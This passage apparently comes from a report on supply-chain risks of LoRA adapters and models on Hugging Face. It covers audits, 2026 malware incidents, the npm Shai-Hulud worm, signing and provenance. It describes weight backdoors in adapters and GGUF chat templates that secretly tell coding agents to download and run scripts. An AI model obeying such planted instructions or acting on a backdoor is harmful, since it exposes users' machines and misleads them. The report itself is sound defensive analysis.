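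Hugging Face doesn't seem to publish a separate total for adapters. Lelle puts the number at hundreds of thousands but gives no source. In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues report more than 36,000 results from a search of the site for "LoRA". Such a search misses adapters without the word in their description, and some of the results may not be adapters.

Counts for individual base models are more precise. Hugging Face lists the adapters whose uploaders declared a given model as the base. Liu and colleagues inspected the configuration files in four of these lists on 8 May 2025.

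| Declared base | Adapters | LoRA adapters | LoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,909 | 1,836 | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 | 95.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 | 93.9% |

Together, the four models had 4,543 adapters. This count of uploads doesn't show how many people use the adapters. It also relies on what uploaders declare, so an adapter with the wrong base model in its configuration file would be listed under the wrong model.

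### Searching for an adapter and finding one for another model

*Audit Before You Merge*, a paper on merging, gives an idea of what users find when they look for an adapter. The researchers collected adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. For each model, they searched Hugging Face with several phrases that combined "lora" with the model's name. They removed duplicates and adapters they had already picked by hand, then shuffled the rest and took 40.

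Each adapter had to declare a base that exactly matched the intended model's name, and its weight update had to be large enough to have an effect. The researchers measured the update's overall size across all its matrices and required a value above 1.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in the sample | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Loaded successfully | 35 | 27 | 62 |
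| Declared another base (share of those that loaded) | 15 (43%) | 26 (96%) | 41 (66%) |
| Update close to zero (share of those that loaded) | 10 (29%) | 1 (4%) | 11 (18%) |
| Passed both checks (share of the sample) | 6 (15%) | 0 | 6 (7.5%) |

The Llama figures don't quite add up. Of the 35 adapters that loaded, 15 declared another base and 10 had almost no effect, so at least 10 should have passed, but only six did. The other four may have had updates smaller than 1 but too large to count as close to zero.

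The researchers repeated the audit with 40 adapters for each of three other models. The pass rate was 10% for Llama-3.2-1B, 12.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Between 81% and 91% of the adapters that loaded declared a different base model. Across all five models, 18 of 200 adapters passed.

An adapter can fail the check without being faulty, so these results don't show that more than nine in ten public adapters are faulty. As the researchers acknowledge, an adapter for version 0.2 of Mistral fails the check for version 0.3 but is suitable for people who use version 0.2. They also took their sample from search results, which Hugging Face ranks by factors such as relevance and likes, so it doesn't represent all uploads equally. With only 80 adapters, sampling error alone means the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 15%.

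The check on names may also be too strict. For Llama, the researchers compared the base model each adapter declared with the name of a copy of Meta's model uploaded by NousResearch. An adapter that named Meta's own page could count as a mismatch even though the weights are the same. An adapter that named a quantised copy of the right model would fail for the same reason.

The audit mainly measures how often a search for one model leads to an adapter for another. This matters for the spread of backdoors because people could accidentally load an adapter directly onto the wrong base model. Someone looking for Mistral 0.3 adapters would have found almost only adapters for versions 0.1 and 0.2. The three versions have nearly the same layout, so many of these files would load without an error.

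The audit does not show how often people make this mistake, which they can avoid by letting the loader fetch the declared base.

The second check found adapters that do almost nothing. One of them, advertised as a programming adapter, had a total update of 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four adapters the researchers chose for their merges. It didn't change the model's most likely next word on any of ten test prompts. An adapter this weak is unlikely to have a working backdoor, but it also has no useful skill.

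Neither check tests for poisoning. *Audit Before You Merge* describes backdoors as a separate safety problem, since a poisoned adapter would pass both checks if its configuration file listed the correct base model and its update was of normal size.

### A Llama 3 adapter on Llama 3.1

While collecting adapters for their merges, the same researchers found one whose Hugging Face page listed it for Llama 3.1. The base model in its configuration file was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model, and its title also contained "Llama-3-8B". A user who relied on the page would have attached the adapter to the wrong model.

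The researchers first compared Llama 3.1 with and without this mismatched adapter on ten short prompts. The most likely next word was the same on eight of them, compared with only six for a maths adapter made for Llama 3.1. The mismatched adapter also changed the word probabilities and the wording of short answers less than the maths adapter did, so nothing in the test suggested a problem.

They then added it to a merge of four suitable adapters, all at full weight. They tested maths on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, and programming on HumanEval, which has 164.

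| Adapters merged into Llama 3.1 | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| Four suitable adapters | 61.5% | 47.6% |
| The same four and the adapter with almost no effect | 61.2% | 47.6% |
| The same four and the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% | 40.9% |
| The same four and both of the others | 36.7% | 42.7% |

The Llama 3 adapter lowered the maths score by 23.4 points according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 22.2. The programming score fell by 6.7 points, or 11 problems, which could partly be due to chance.

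The researchers attribute the damage to the mismatch between the two versions of Llama, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The adapter's update had a total size of about 46, almost three times that of the largest suitable adapter, so it might have disrupted the merge even on the right base model. The adapter may also perform poorly at maths. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to test it on Llama 3, or add an equally large adapter made for Llama 3.1. In the experiments on direct loading between related models, most adapters kept at least part of their benefit, which also gives some reason to doubt that the mismatch caused the damage.

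Whatever the cause, a brief trial didn't predict how the adapter would behave in a merge. A user could keep an adapter made for a different model because its answers look normal, then publish a merge that contains it. A backdoor in such an adapter might still work to some extent, as in the 2024 experiments with Llama-2-chat. Nobody has reported a backdoor in the adapter from this case, so the case doesn't show whether one would work.

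*Audit Before You Merge* also points to a gap in the merging study by Liu, Je and colleagues, who removed only adapters with wrongly shaped matrices or invalid numbers. Those filters would miss an adapter for Llama 3, because its matrices have the expected shapes.

### How models descend from one another

Direct loading works best between models with a common parent, so a poisoned adapter can reach more models if its base belongs to a large family. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced such families on Hugging Face. They started with 3,859 applications on the site and found the 2,975 models they used. They then used a program to follow the links on each model's page to the model it came from and to the models fine-tuned from it, which produced a collection of 109,211 models.

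In this collection, 98,436 models (90.1%) descended from 161 base models, an average of about 611 per base model. Most chains of fine-tuning had no more than two steps. The longest had 40 and started from a model by the company Cohere, while the chains from two older models, GPT-2 and T5-small, had more than 15. A 40-step chain may be the work of one person who uploaded each stage of a project, so it doesn't necessarily involve 40 people.

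The 90% figure probably overstates how concentrated the hub is. Ma and colleagues found most of their models by following links from models that applications already used, so large families were certain to fill most of the collection. A model with no declared relatives could enter only if one of the applications used it. The 161 base models are also simply those with the widest family trees.

Even so, the result suggests that an adapter made for a popular base model might load on hundreds of related models. It is unclear how many of them would preserve the adapter's behaviour. Some descendants differ only slightly from their parent, while others have had much more training, and the links don't show how much the weights changed.

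The links between models and their parents depend on what uploaders declare, and many declarations are incomplete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. More than half had no entry for the licence or for the reuse method, meaning how someone made the model from its parent, for example by fine-tuning, quantisation or merging.

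Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to fill in the missing entries using a repository's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. Adapting a model tends to change these settings in characteristic ways. For example, quantising a model usually adds settings for quantisation. On entries with a known answer, the classifiers identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

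Before this step, the researchers could trace the reuse methods along 31,795 chains of models. Afterwards, they could trace them along 131,788, about four times as many. The paper calls this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the share of the final chains that were previously untraceable. Many models that had looked like isolated merges belonged to longer histories with several kinds of step.

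The new labels are predictions, and they describe only how a model was made. To recall a poisoned adapter, a hub would need to know which merges include it. A "merge" label narrows the search but doesn't identify the files that were merged. Ajibode and colleagues also note that merging makes a model's ancestry harder to trace, because a merged model has several parents.

### Where flagged models end up

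In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar checked whether people stop using a model once a scanner has flagged it as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub, the records of fine-tuned models and applications hosted by Hugging Face for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
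|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned by others | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Users had downloaded the 419 derived models 22,963 times, and Protect AI had also flagged 43 of them. The spread was very uneven, with four parent models accounting for 206 of the 419. Users had downloaded one of these four, a model for classifying text by tone, more than 655,000 times, and its name appeared in 449 code repositories.

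A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 occurrences, is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A flag doesn't prove bad intentions either. The flagged model with the most derivatives is YOLO11, an image-recognition model uploaded by its developer, Ultralytics.

The flags fall into three categories. The first covers files that can run code when someone opens them, mostly because they use the older pickle format. The second covers unsafe operations that run while the model is in use. The third, which Protect AI calls "backdoor", covers hidden changes to the model's architecture that produce manipulated outputs for certain inputs. It does not include backdoors that consist only of altered numbers in an otherwise normal model, and Nguyen and colleagues state that the scanner does not cover data poisoning.

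The study doesn't break down all 16,977 models by category, only the 289 whose use in code was examined more closely. Of these, 237 had flags for code that runs when the model is opened and 59 for unsafe operations during use, so some had both. None had a backdoor flag. The study is therefore almost entirely about unsafe files, and the 22% is not an estimate of how often people use poisoned models.

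Warnings on a hub often fail to reach programmers. Nguyen and colleagues looked for code that loads a flagged model in a way that matches its weakness. They found 554 such places, and 553 of them met the conditions for the weakness. In 261 cases, the programmer had left out or switched off an available protection, and in 272 the chosen loading function offered none. None of the recurring code patterns checked who had made the model or whether its file had changed.

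Adapters were rare in this sample. Only 7 of the 817 code repositories in the detailed analysis loaded models mainly through PEFT, so the findings mainly describe full models. The researchers started from flagged models of all kinds, so this count is weak evidence of how common adapters are in software generally.

Unsafe files and poisoned weights also spread differently. Someone who fine-tunes a flagged model and saves the result in the safetensors format removes the old file's code. Of the 24 models derived from the text classifier mentioned above, four had switched to safetensors. A backdoor in the weights would survive the change of format intact, though the fine-tuning might weaken it.

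### Attacks on users of Hugging Face in 2026

Attackers have used Hugging Face to distribute malware. In May 2026, someone uploaded a copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April to find personal information in text. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy's description was almost identical to the original's. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

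The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. The number of real victims is therefore unknown, but the case shows that popularity on a hub can be faked. This weakens the assumption that a poisoned adapter has to be good to attract users.

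HiddenLayer found that another account had uploaded six more repositories with a nearly identical script two weeks earlier. Several used the names of well-known models. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar case from October, in which people who thought they were running Alibaba's Qwen2 were mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fake copies contained no neural network.

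In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of these was malicious.

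A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can use it to add instructions that the user never sees. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) gives the downloads for each of the two methods that the attackers used:

| Method | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
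| A Windows program for remote control, attached after the model's weights, and a template that makes the model ask the user to run it | 2 | 1,946 |
| A template that tells coding agents to download and run a script | 3 | 482 |

In the first method, the attacker uploaded the files with the hidden program and changed the templates a few days later. People who downloaded early versions received the program but not the instructions that lead a user to start it. A check done only at upload would have missed the template change.

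The second method closely resembles a backdoor, because the template adds its hidden instruction only when the user's message contains a particular phrase. The phrase is so common that many users would type it without knowing about the attack. But the attack does not involve the weights, so a tool published by Düzgün can remove it completely by rebuilding the file with a clean template and the same weights. Rebuilding the file this way would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

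Models in other formats often have a chat template in a separate file, and *Audit Before You Merge* found that some adapters also come with one. A poisoned template could therefore reach users along with a harmless adapter if their software reads the template from the adapter's folder. No one has reported such an attack.

Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models, but that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

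The closest case to a malicious adapter in these reports is a repository that Ali (2026) describes in *Malicious ML Model Report*. Its two weights files had names typical of LoRA adapters for image models and used the pickle format. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran commands, collected information about the computer and contacted outside servers. When Ali reported the repository in May 2026, Hugging Face had marked it as unsafe but had not removed it.

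The repository's name included the word "test", so its owner may have been experimenting, although Ali considers the behaviour consistent with malicious activity. Either way, the danger came from code that runs when someone opens the file, even if the file contains no working adapter. A loader that accepts only safetensors would have rejected these files.

Attackers could also exploit weaknesses in the software that loads models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the security company Zafran found flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image models. A specially prepared repository could run code on a user's computer despite a setting meant to prevent this. Hugging Face released a corrected version in May 2026, before Zafran published its findings in July.

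The same article mentions that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July. An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace an adapter without the uploader's knowledge, but the article doesn't describe any changes to stored models.

### No confirmed case of a poisoned adapter

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to exist of an attacker releasing an adapter with a backdoor in its weights. Hugging Face does host poisoned adapters, but as research material. The site links 32 models to Lelle's paper on poisoned security filters, and at least one has the word "poison" in its name. Anyone who finds these files can see what they are, but that would no longer be clear if somebody merged one into another adapter and uploaded the result under a new name.

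The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance because the large scans did not look for poisoned adapters. Protect AI's scanner searches for unsafe files and suspicious architectures, and Düzgün's search covered chat templates and hidden programs. A poisoned adapter in a normal safetensors file would pass both.

Testing the behaviour of thousands of adapters is impractical when the trigger is unknown, as Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues point out in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026).

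Malware also leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections, whereas a backdoor may leave only a strange answer. Ma and colleagues collected problems that users had reported with models and kept 325 after manual checks. None of their 13 categories was for backdoors. They classed one report of a model that sometimes returned an empty answer as "hallucination", so odd behaviour can evidently get a familiar label even when nobody has found its cause.

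A short calculation shows how much the quality of the search matters. Let d be the chance that somebody would have found and reported a poisoned adapter by now if at least one were in circulation. After a search without a result, the odds that one exists are

odds after = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a backdoor exists, and d is the chance that it would have been reported if it did. If d is 90%, the lack of a report lowers the probability to about 9%. If d is 5%, the probability falls only to about 49%. These values are invented, but few people have looked, so the true value of d for a subtle backdoor is probably much closer to 5%. It should be higher for a backdoor that makes an agent download malware, because the victim or a security company might trace the download back to the model.

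An audit of a random sample would give better evidence. If testers examined 300 adapters with a method that never missed a backdoor and found none, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% were poisoned. With a method that catches only half of all backdoors, they would need about 600 adapters for the same result. Even then, if Hugging Face had 200,000 adapters, up to about 2,000 could be poisoned.

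The aims of the attackers in known cases also suggest that poisoned adapters really are rare. They wanted passwords, cryptocurrency or control of a computer, and a script or a hidden program gets these more directly than a backdoor in the weights. A poisoned adapter would suit someone who wants to influence what a model recommends, get past a security filter or misdirect an agent without leaving a suspicious file. None of the hub studies measured how many attackers have such aims.

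## How a poisoned adapter differs from a compromised software package

Programmers have built software from strangers' code for decades, and attackers have long tampered with that code. Registries and security agencies have developed ways to prevent such attacks, find them and recall the affected packages. Some of these methods also work for adapters, but others rely on properties of code that weights lack.

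### Software dependencies

A software dependency is a component that a program needs, usually written by somebody else, such as code for drawing charts. As *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes, programmers normally list the packages they need in a file called a manifest, and a program called a package manager downloads them. Each package has a name and a version number. If a package has its own manifest, the package manager also downloads the packages listed there, and so on.

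*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects used to build AI systems. The projects list 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 when those packages' own dependencies are included. Together, these packages contain nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves.

Manifests often accept a range of versions, so the package manager also writes a lockfile, which records the exact version it chose for every package. The lockfile usually includes a hash of each package, which is a short string calculated from the package's contents. Changing a single character of the package produces a different hash, so anyone who installs from the same lockfile gets the same code or an error.

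An adapter depends on its base model much less strictly than a software package depends on the software it requires. Many adapters also work on close relatives of their base model, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far when they write that a LoRA adapter requires the exact model it was trained on. They add that no manifest expresses this requirement and no software enforces it. The configuration file normally does name a base model, but that name isn't binding, and no file lists the models on which the adapter works.

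Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that mismatched software tends to fail with an error message, while a mismatched AI system keeps running and gives plausible answers. The Llama 3 adapter that someone listed for Llama 3.1 is an example.

Programmers often manage full models loosely too. Yasmin and colleagues studied 401 GitHub projects that rely on pretrained models. The projects scattered model names across code, configuration files and documentation, and few tracked versions. Only 21.2% documented these dependencies outside the code. A team with such a project might struggle to find out whether it uses a model newly reported as malicious.

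### The Shai-Hulud worm

npm is the standard registry and package manager for JavaScript. According to GitHub, which runs it, developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day. In September 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) known as Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 npm packages.

The worm entered through package maintainers' accounts that attackers had taken over, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. It used an npm feature that automatically runs a script after a package is installed. The script searched the computer for passwords and access keys using a legitimate program for finding exposed secrets, as described in *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws.

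*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes what the malware did after stealing a developer's credentials. It sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to other packages and published the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of those could spread the malware in the same way.

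GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September, and the security company Socket made it public the next day. Early counts of affected packages varied. On 23 September, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) put the number at over 180, while CISA put it at over 500.

GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. CISA told organisations to search their lockfiles and stored copies for infected versions, change all developers' credentials and return to known safe versions from before 16 September. A version from before that date could still be infected, because the worm was already active on 14 September. Similar attacks continued over the following year, according to GitHub, and some spread malware to hundreds of projects.

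The table compares the worm with a poisoned adapter such as the one for recipes.

| Stage | Shai-Hulud | Poisoned adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker publishes through stolen accounts | The attacker uploads a useful adapter, usually needing no stolen account |
| Activation | npm runs the script during installation | A user loads the adapter and the trigger appears in the input |
| Spread | The script publishes infected versions of other packages | People load the file on other models, convert it, merge it and upload the results |
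| Discovery | Security companies find the script and list the affected packages | A tester needs a suitable detector or an input close to the trigger |
| Recall | GitHub removes packages, and users search their lockfiles | The hub removes the file, but merged versions have other names |

An attacker could also take over an adapter maker's account. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. They add that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. A stolen account would let the attacker replace an adapter that people already trust, instead of waiting for a new one to become popular.

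### Reading code and reading weights

Suppose an attacker hides the rhubarb behaviour in an ordinary recipe program by adding an instruction to recommend the custard brand when a question mentions rhubarb. A reviewer who compares the new version with the previous one line by line will see that instruction, or at least some unexplained code. Attackers can make code hard to read, but a patient specialist can usually work out what it does.

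If the attacker puts the same behaviour in an adapter, the reviewer can still subtract the old weights from the new ones. But this produces several million small differences, and honest retraining would also change nearly all the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore distinguish files whose behaviour people can infer by reading them, such as scripts, from trained files, whose behaviour they can't. Detectors that examine the weights help only a little.

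A flagged adapter is harder to review than a flagged software package. GitHub scans every new version of every npm package and finds malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day. A person confirms each finding before the company acts, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. A hub that scanned adapters would also need people to confirm its findings, but they would have no suspicious code to read. They would have to load the adapter on a base model and search for a trigger.

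### What a script and an adapter can do

An installation script has the same permissions as the person who runs it. Shai-Hulud's script therefore did much the same thing everywhere, although its success depended on which credentials it found. CERT/CC advises users to disable installation scripts where feasible. Doing so would have prevented this kind of activation.

The same matrices in an adapter produce both the skill and the backdoor, so there is no separate script to disable. The harm also varies with the base model. The brand backdoor in Liu and colleagues' coding adapter was far weaker on Llama-2-chat than on Llama-2. A warning about a package can list the affected versions, but a warning about an adapter would ideally list the affected combinations of adapter, base model and strength, and nobody could test them all.

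Weights also can't open a file or contact a server. They only change a model's output, which causes harm when a person or a program acts on it. The recipe adapter, for example, causes harm when a shopper buys the custard. The security filter in Lelle's experiments could do more damage, because other software blocks messages or lets them through based on its verdicts.

The difference largely disappears when the model controls tools. In the usual arrangement, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe, the model writes a structured request and another program turns it into an action, such as running a command or sending data to a service. Dong and colleagues' poisoned agent usually produced a working command to download and run the attacker's script. If the operator lets such commands run without approval, the adapter can do anything the agent's account permits. Restricting that account limits the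 damage from both malicious packages and poisoned adapters.

### Spreading with and without help

A simple model shows why it matters that a worm needs no help. Let R be the average number of new working copies that each working copy leads to. Starting from one copy, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), if R is below 1

If R is above 1, the number of infections grows with every round until few targets are left. R can easily exceed 1 for Shai-Hulud, because a developer who installs one infected package and has permission to publish ten others could spread the infection to all ten without deciding to publish anything.

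For an adapter, R is the average number of new uploads made from it, multiplied by the share of those uploads in which the backdoor still works. If each poisoned adapter led to an average of 0.5 new uploads and the backdoor survived in 60% of them, R would be 0.3 and the expected total would be about 1.4 copies.

No one has measured R for adapters, but the study of flagged models by Nguyen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the number of new uploads. Flagged models had about 0.025 fine-tuned descendants on average, while the top four had about 50 each. A typical poisoned adapter would therefore probably have none, while a very popular one could have dozens. These figures cover full models whose uploaders named the parent, and undeclared merges of adapters would raise the number.

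People can also stop the spread of an adapter without knowing about the backdoor, for example by moving on to a newer base model. A worm keeps spreading until someone removes it or it runs out of usable credentials.

### Recalling copies that have other names

Software advisories work because packages keep their names and versions. For example, *CVE-2026-45804* in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in one library and lists the release that fixed it, 0.38.0. A program can compare a project's lockfile with such entries and warn the project's developers, even if the project depends on the affected package only through several others.

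An advisory for an adapter could give its name and hash, which people could use to find exact copies anywhere. These would not help them find the full model in the earlier chain of re-uploads, which contained half of the recipe adapter's update, because that file has a new name and an unrelated hash.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a recall that failed for lack of records. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. But no software connected the dataset to the models, so nobody could compile a complete list of them.

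Software recalls are imperfect too. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a container image may combine packages from many sources without a single manifest listing them all. But a compromised package's code usually stays recognisable inside the image, so a scanner can look for it. Merging mixes an adapter's numbers with those of other adapters and the base model, so a scanner has no intact piece to look for.

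A good bill of materials, the software industry's term for a list of everything that went into a product, would help with recalls. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software, and report that such lists are not yet widely used for AI models. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. About 5% of the invited users took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower.

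Even developers who try to be open may not know every model and dataset their own model depends on. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the models and datasets behind four unusually well-documented language-model releases. They found 1,060 dependencies, including some the developers had not known about, in chains of up to eight steps. The true number is probably higher because the agent could only find documented dependencies. Many of the dependencies it found were models that generated or filtered training data, so an inventory limited to merged weights would miss them.

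### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Adapters are files, so the software industry's methods for protecting files work on them with little change. The table shows what each method establishes and what a poisoned adapter could still hide. The descriptions of provenance records and inventories follow *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
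|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier | Whether the recorded file already had a backdoor |
| Signature | A particular person or organisation signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest and careful |
| Provenance record | Which source material and computer environment produced the file | Whether the training data contained poison |
| Component inventory | Which components the maker listed | Components the maker left out, and how the listed ones behave |

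Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a signing system for open-source software, to AI models. The publisher logs in through a company such as Google or Microsoft, and the software creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links the public key to the publisher's identity. The publisher then signs the model's hash with the private key and adds the signature to a public log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The private key is no longer needed after this, so the publisher doesn't have to store it and nobody can steal it later.

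Signing lets a user confirm that a file comes from the named publisher and that neither the hub nor an intruder has changed it. If someone signs a file through a stolen account, the signing log contains an entry that the real publisher can notice. On a powerful server, signing all 30 gigabytes of files for Llama-3.1-8B took 1.5 seconds, while signing a model with 405 billion weights took 32 minutes. Calculating hashes takes most of this time. For a 10-megabyte adapter, the slowest step should be making the log entry, which takes about half a second.

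A signature doesn't show what a model does or how somebody made it, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. If the uploader poisons the recipe adapter and then signs it, the signature is valid and the backdoor is intact. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, which would let users trust the model if the training system was trustworthy. But a user who downloads a stranger's adapter doesn't know whether the training system was trustworthy.

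Provenance records are also harder to check for adapters than for ordinary software. With ordinary software, an independent party can often repeat the build and confirm that the result is identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, note that this works for more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Training usually can't be repeated so exactly, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a provenance record for training shifts the user's trust from the file to whoever issued the record. When someone trains an adapter at home and uploads it, the same person usually supplies both the file and the record.

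Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that trainers publish a cryptographic commitment to their data, so that they can later prove whether a particular example was in the set without revealing the rest. This could help settle a specific suspicion about an honest trainer's dataset. But someone has to know which example to ask about, and a dishonest trainer could leave the poisoned examples out of the commitment. Showing that the finished weights came from the committed data requires a proof of the training itself, and Meiklejohn and colleagues found no system for such proofs that works efficiently for large models.

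### Gaps between the signed file and the running model

A signature protects only the files it covers. The model-signing format from OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, signs a list of file hashes, so one signature can cover an adapter's weights, configuration file and any chat template. But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, which lets an attacker alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking every file prevents this.

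Conversions also break the link to the signed original. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in the GGUF format. None recorded enough about the conversion for someone else to be certain of reproducing the file exactly. The main omission was the software environment, for which GGUF has no field. For 148 of the 198, the original weights and other source data were available.

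The problem seems fixable, since Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced seven of eight test files after supplying two missing settings. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing a model's history into steps that others can repeat, such as quantisation, and steps they can't, such as training. Merging is simple arithmetic, so it should be repeatable if the uploader names every adapter, its weight and the software used. A verifier could then confirm that a merged model contains only the listed adapters, but the check would still succeed if one of them was already poisoned.

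*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that operators may combine models, adapters and prompt templates at runtime. With 20 base models and 100 adapters, 2,000 pairs are possible, even using one adapter at a time. Each file in a pair can have a valid signature even if nobody has approved or tried the two together.

### What hubs support

Hugging Face scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Its documentation also covers scans for unsafe pickle files and exposed passwords, and scanners from the companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says the JFrog scanner searches for malicious code in model files. None of these scans tests what an adapter has learned.

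Uploaders can sign their changes with a personal key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found signed changes for fewer than 2% of models. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, dropped a similar option after few developers adopted it and many signatures proved impossible to verify. Sigstore's temporary keys are meant to make signing easier.

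NVIDIA goes further on its own hub, NGC. It says a badge marks signed models there and users can check the signatures with OpenSSF's tools. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures is still mostly a manual step when companies download models to run them.

It is also unclear how much users would care about a verified name. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 12.5% of users rated a known organisation as critical when choosing a model, compared with 40.3% for the model's size and 37.5% for its documentation. A verified name may matter even less for adapters, because so many come from individuals the user has never heard of.

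### When loading a model also runs code

A poisoned adapter and malicious code can arrive together, and the flaws that Zafran found in Hugging Face's Diffusers library show how this could happen. Some image models need their own code, which Diffusers is supposed to run only after the user agrees. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that the library made this check early in loading but fetched or opened the code later. Code that became visible only at the later stage ran without permission.

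One of the flaws depended on someone changing the repository in the short time between the check and the download. By default, the library requested the latest version both times, so it could check one version and run another. A user who had requested a fixed revision would have received the same files both times. Requesting a fixed revision would not have prevented the other flaws, which didn't depend on such a change. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), one group of these other flaws allowed code to run even if the user had explicitly refused to allow it.

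People install Diffusers about 200,000 times a day, and Infosecurity Magazine reports severity scores of 7.5 to 8.8 out of 10 for the flaws. Neither source mentions an attack that used them, so these figures describe potential reach. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code.

The flaws affected the loading of complete image models, to which users then attach adapters. A model with an adapter already merged into its weights is also a complete model, so an attacker could have published one containing both a poisoned adapter and a file of malicious code. Updating Diffusers would stop the code, and a scanner might find it, but neither would affect the backdoor. Someone who removed the code might wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

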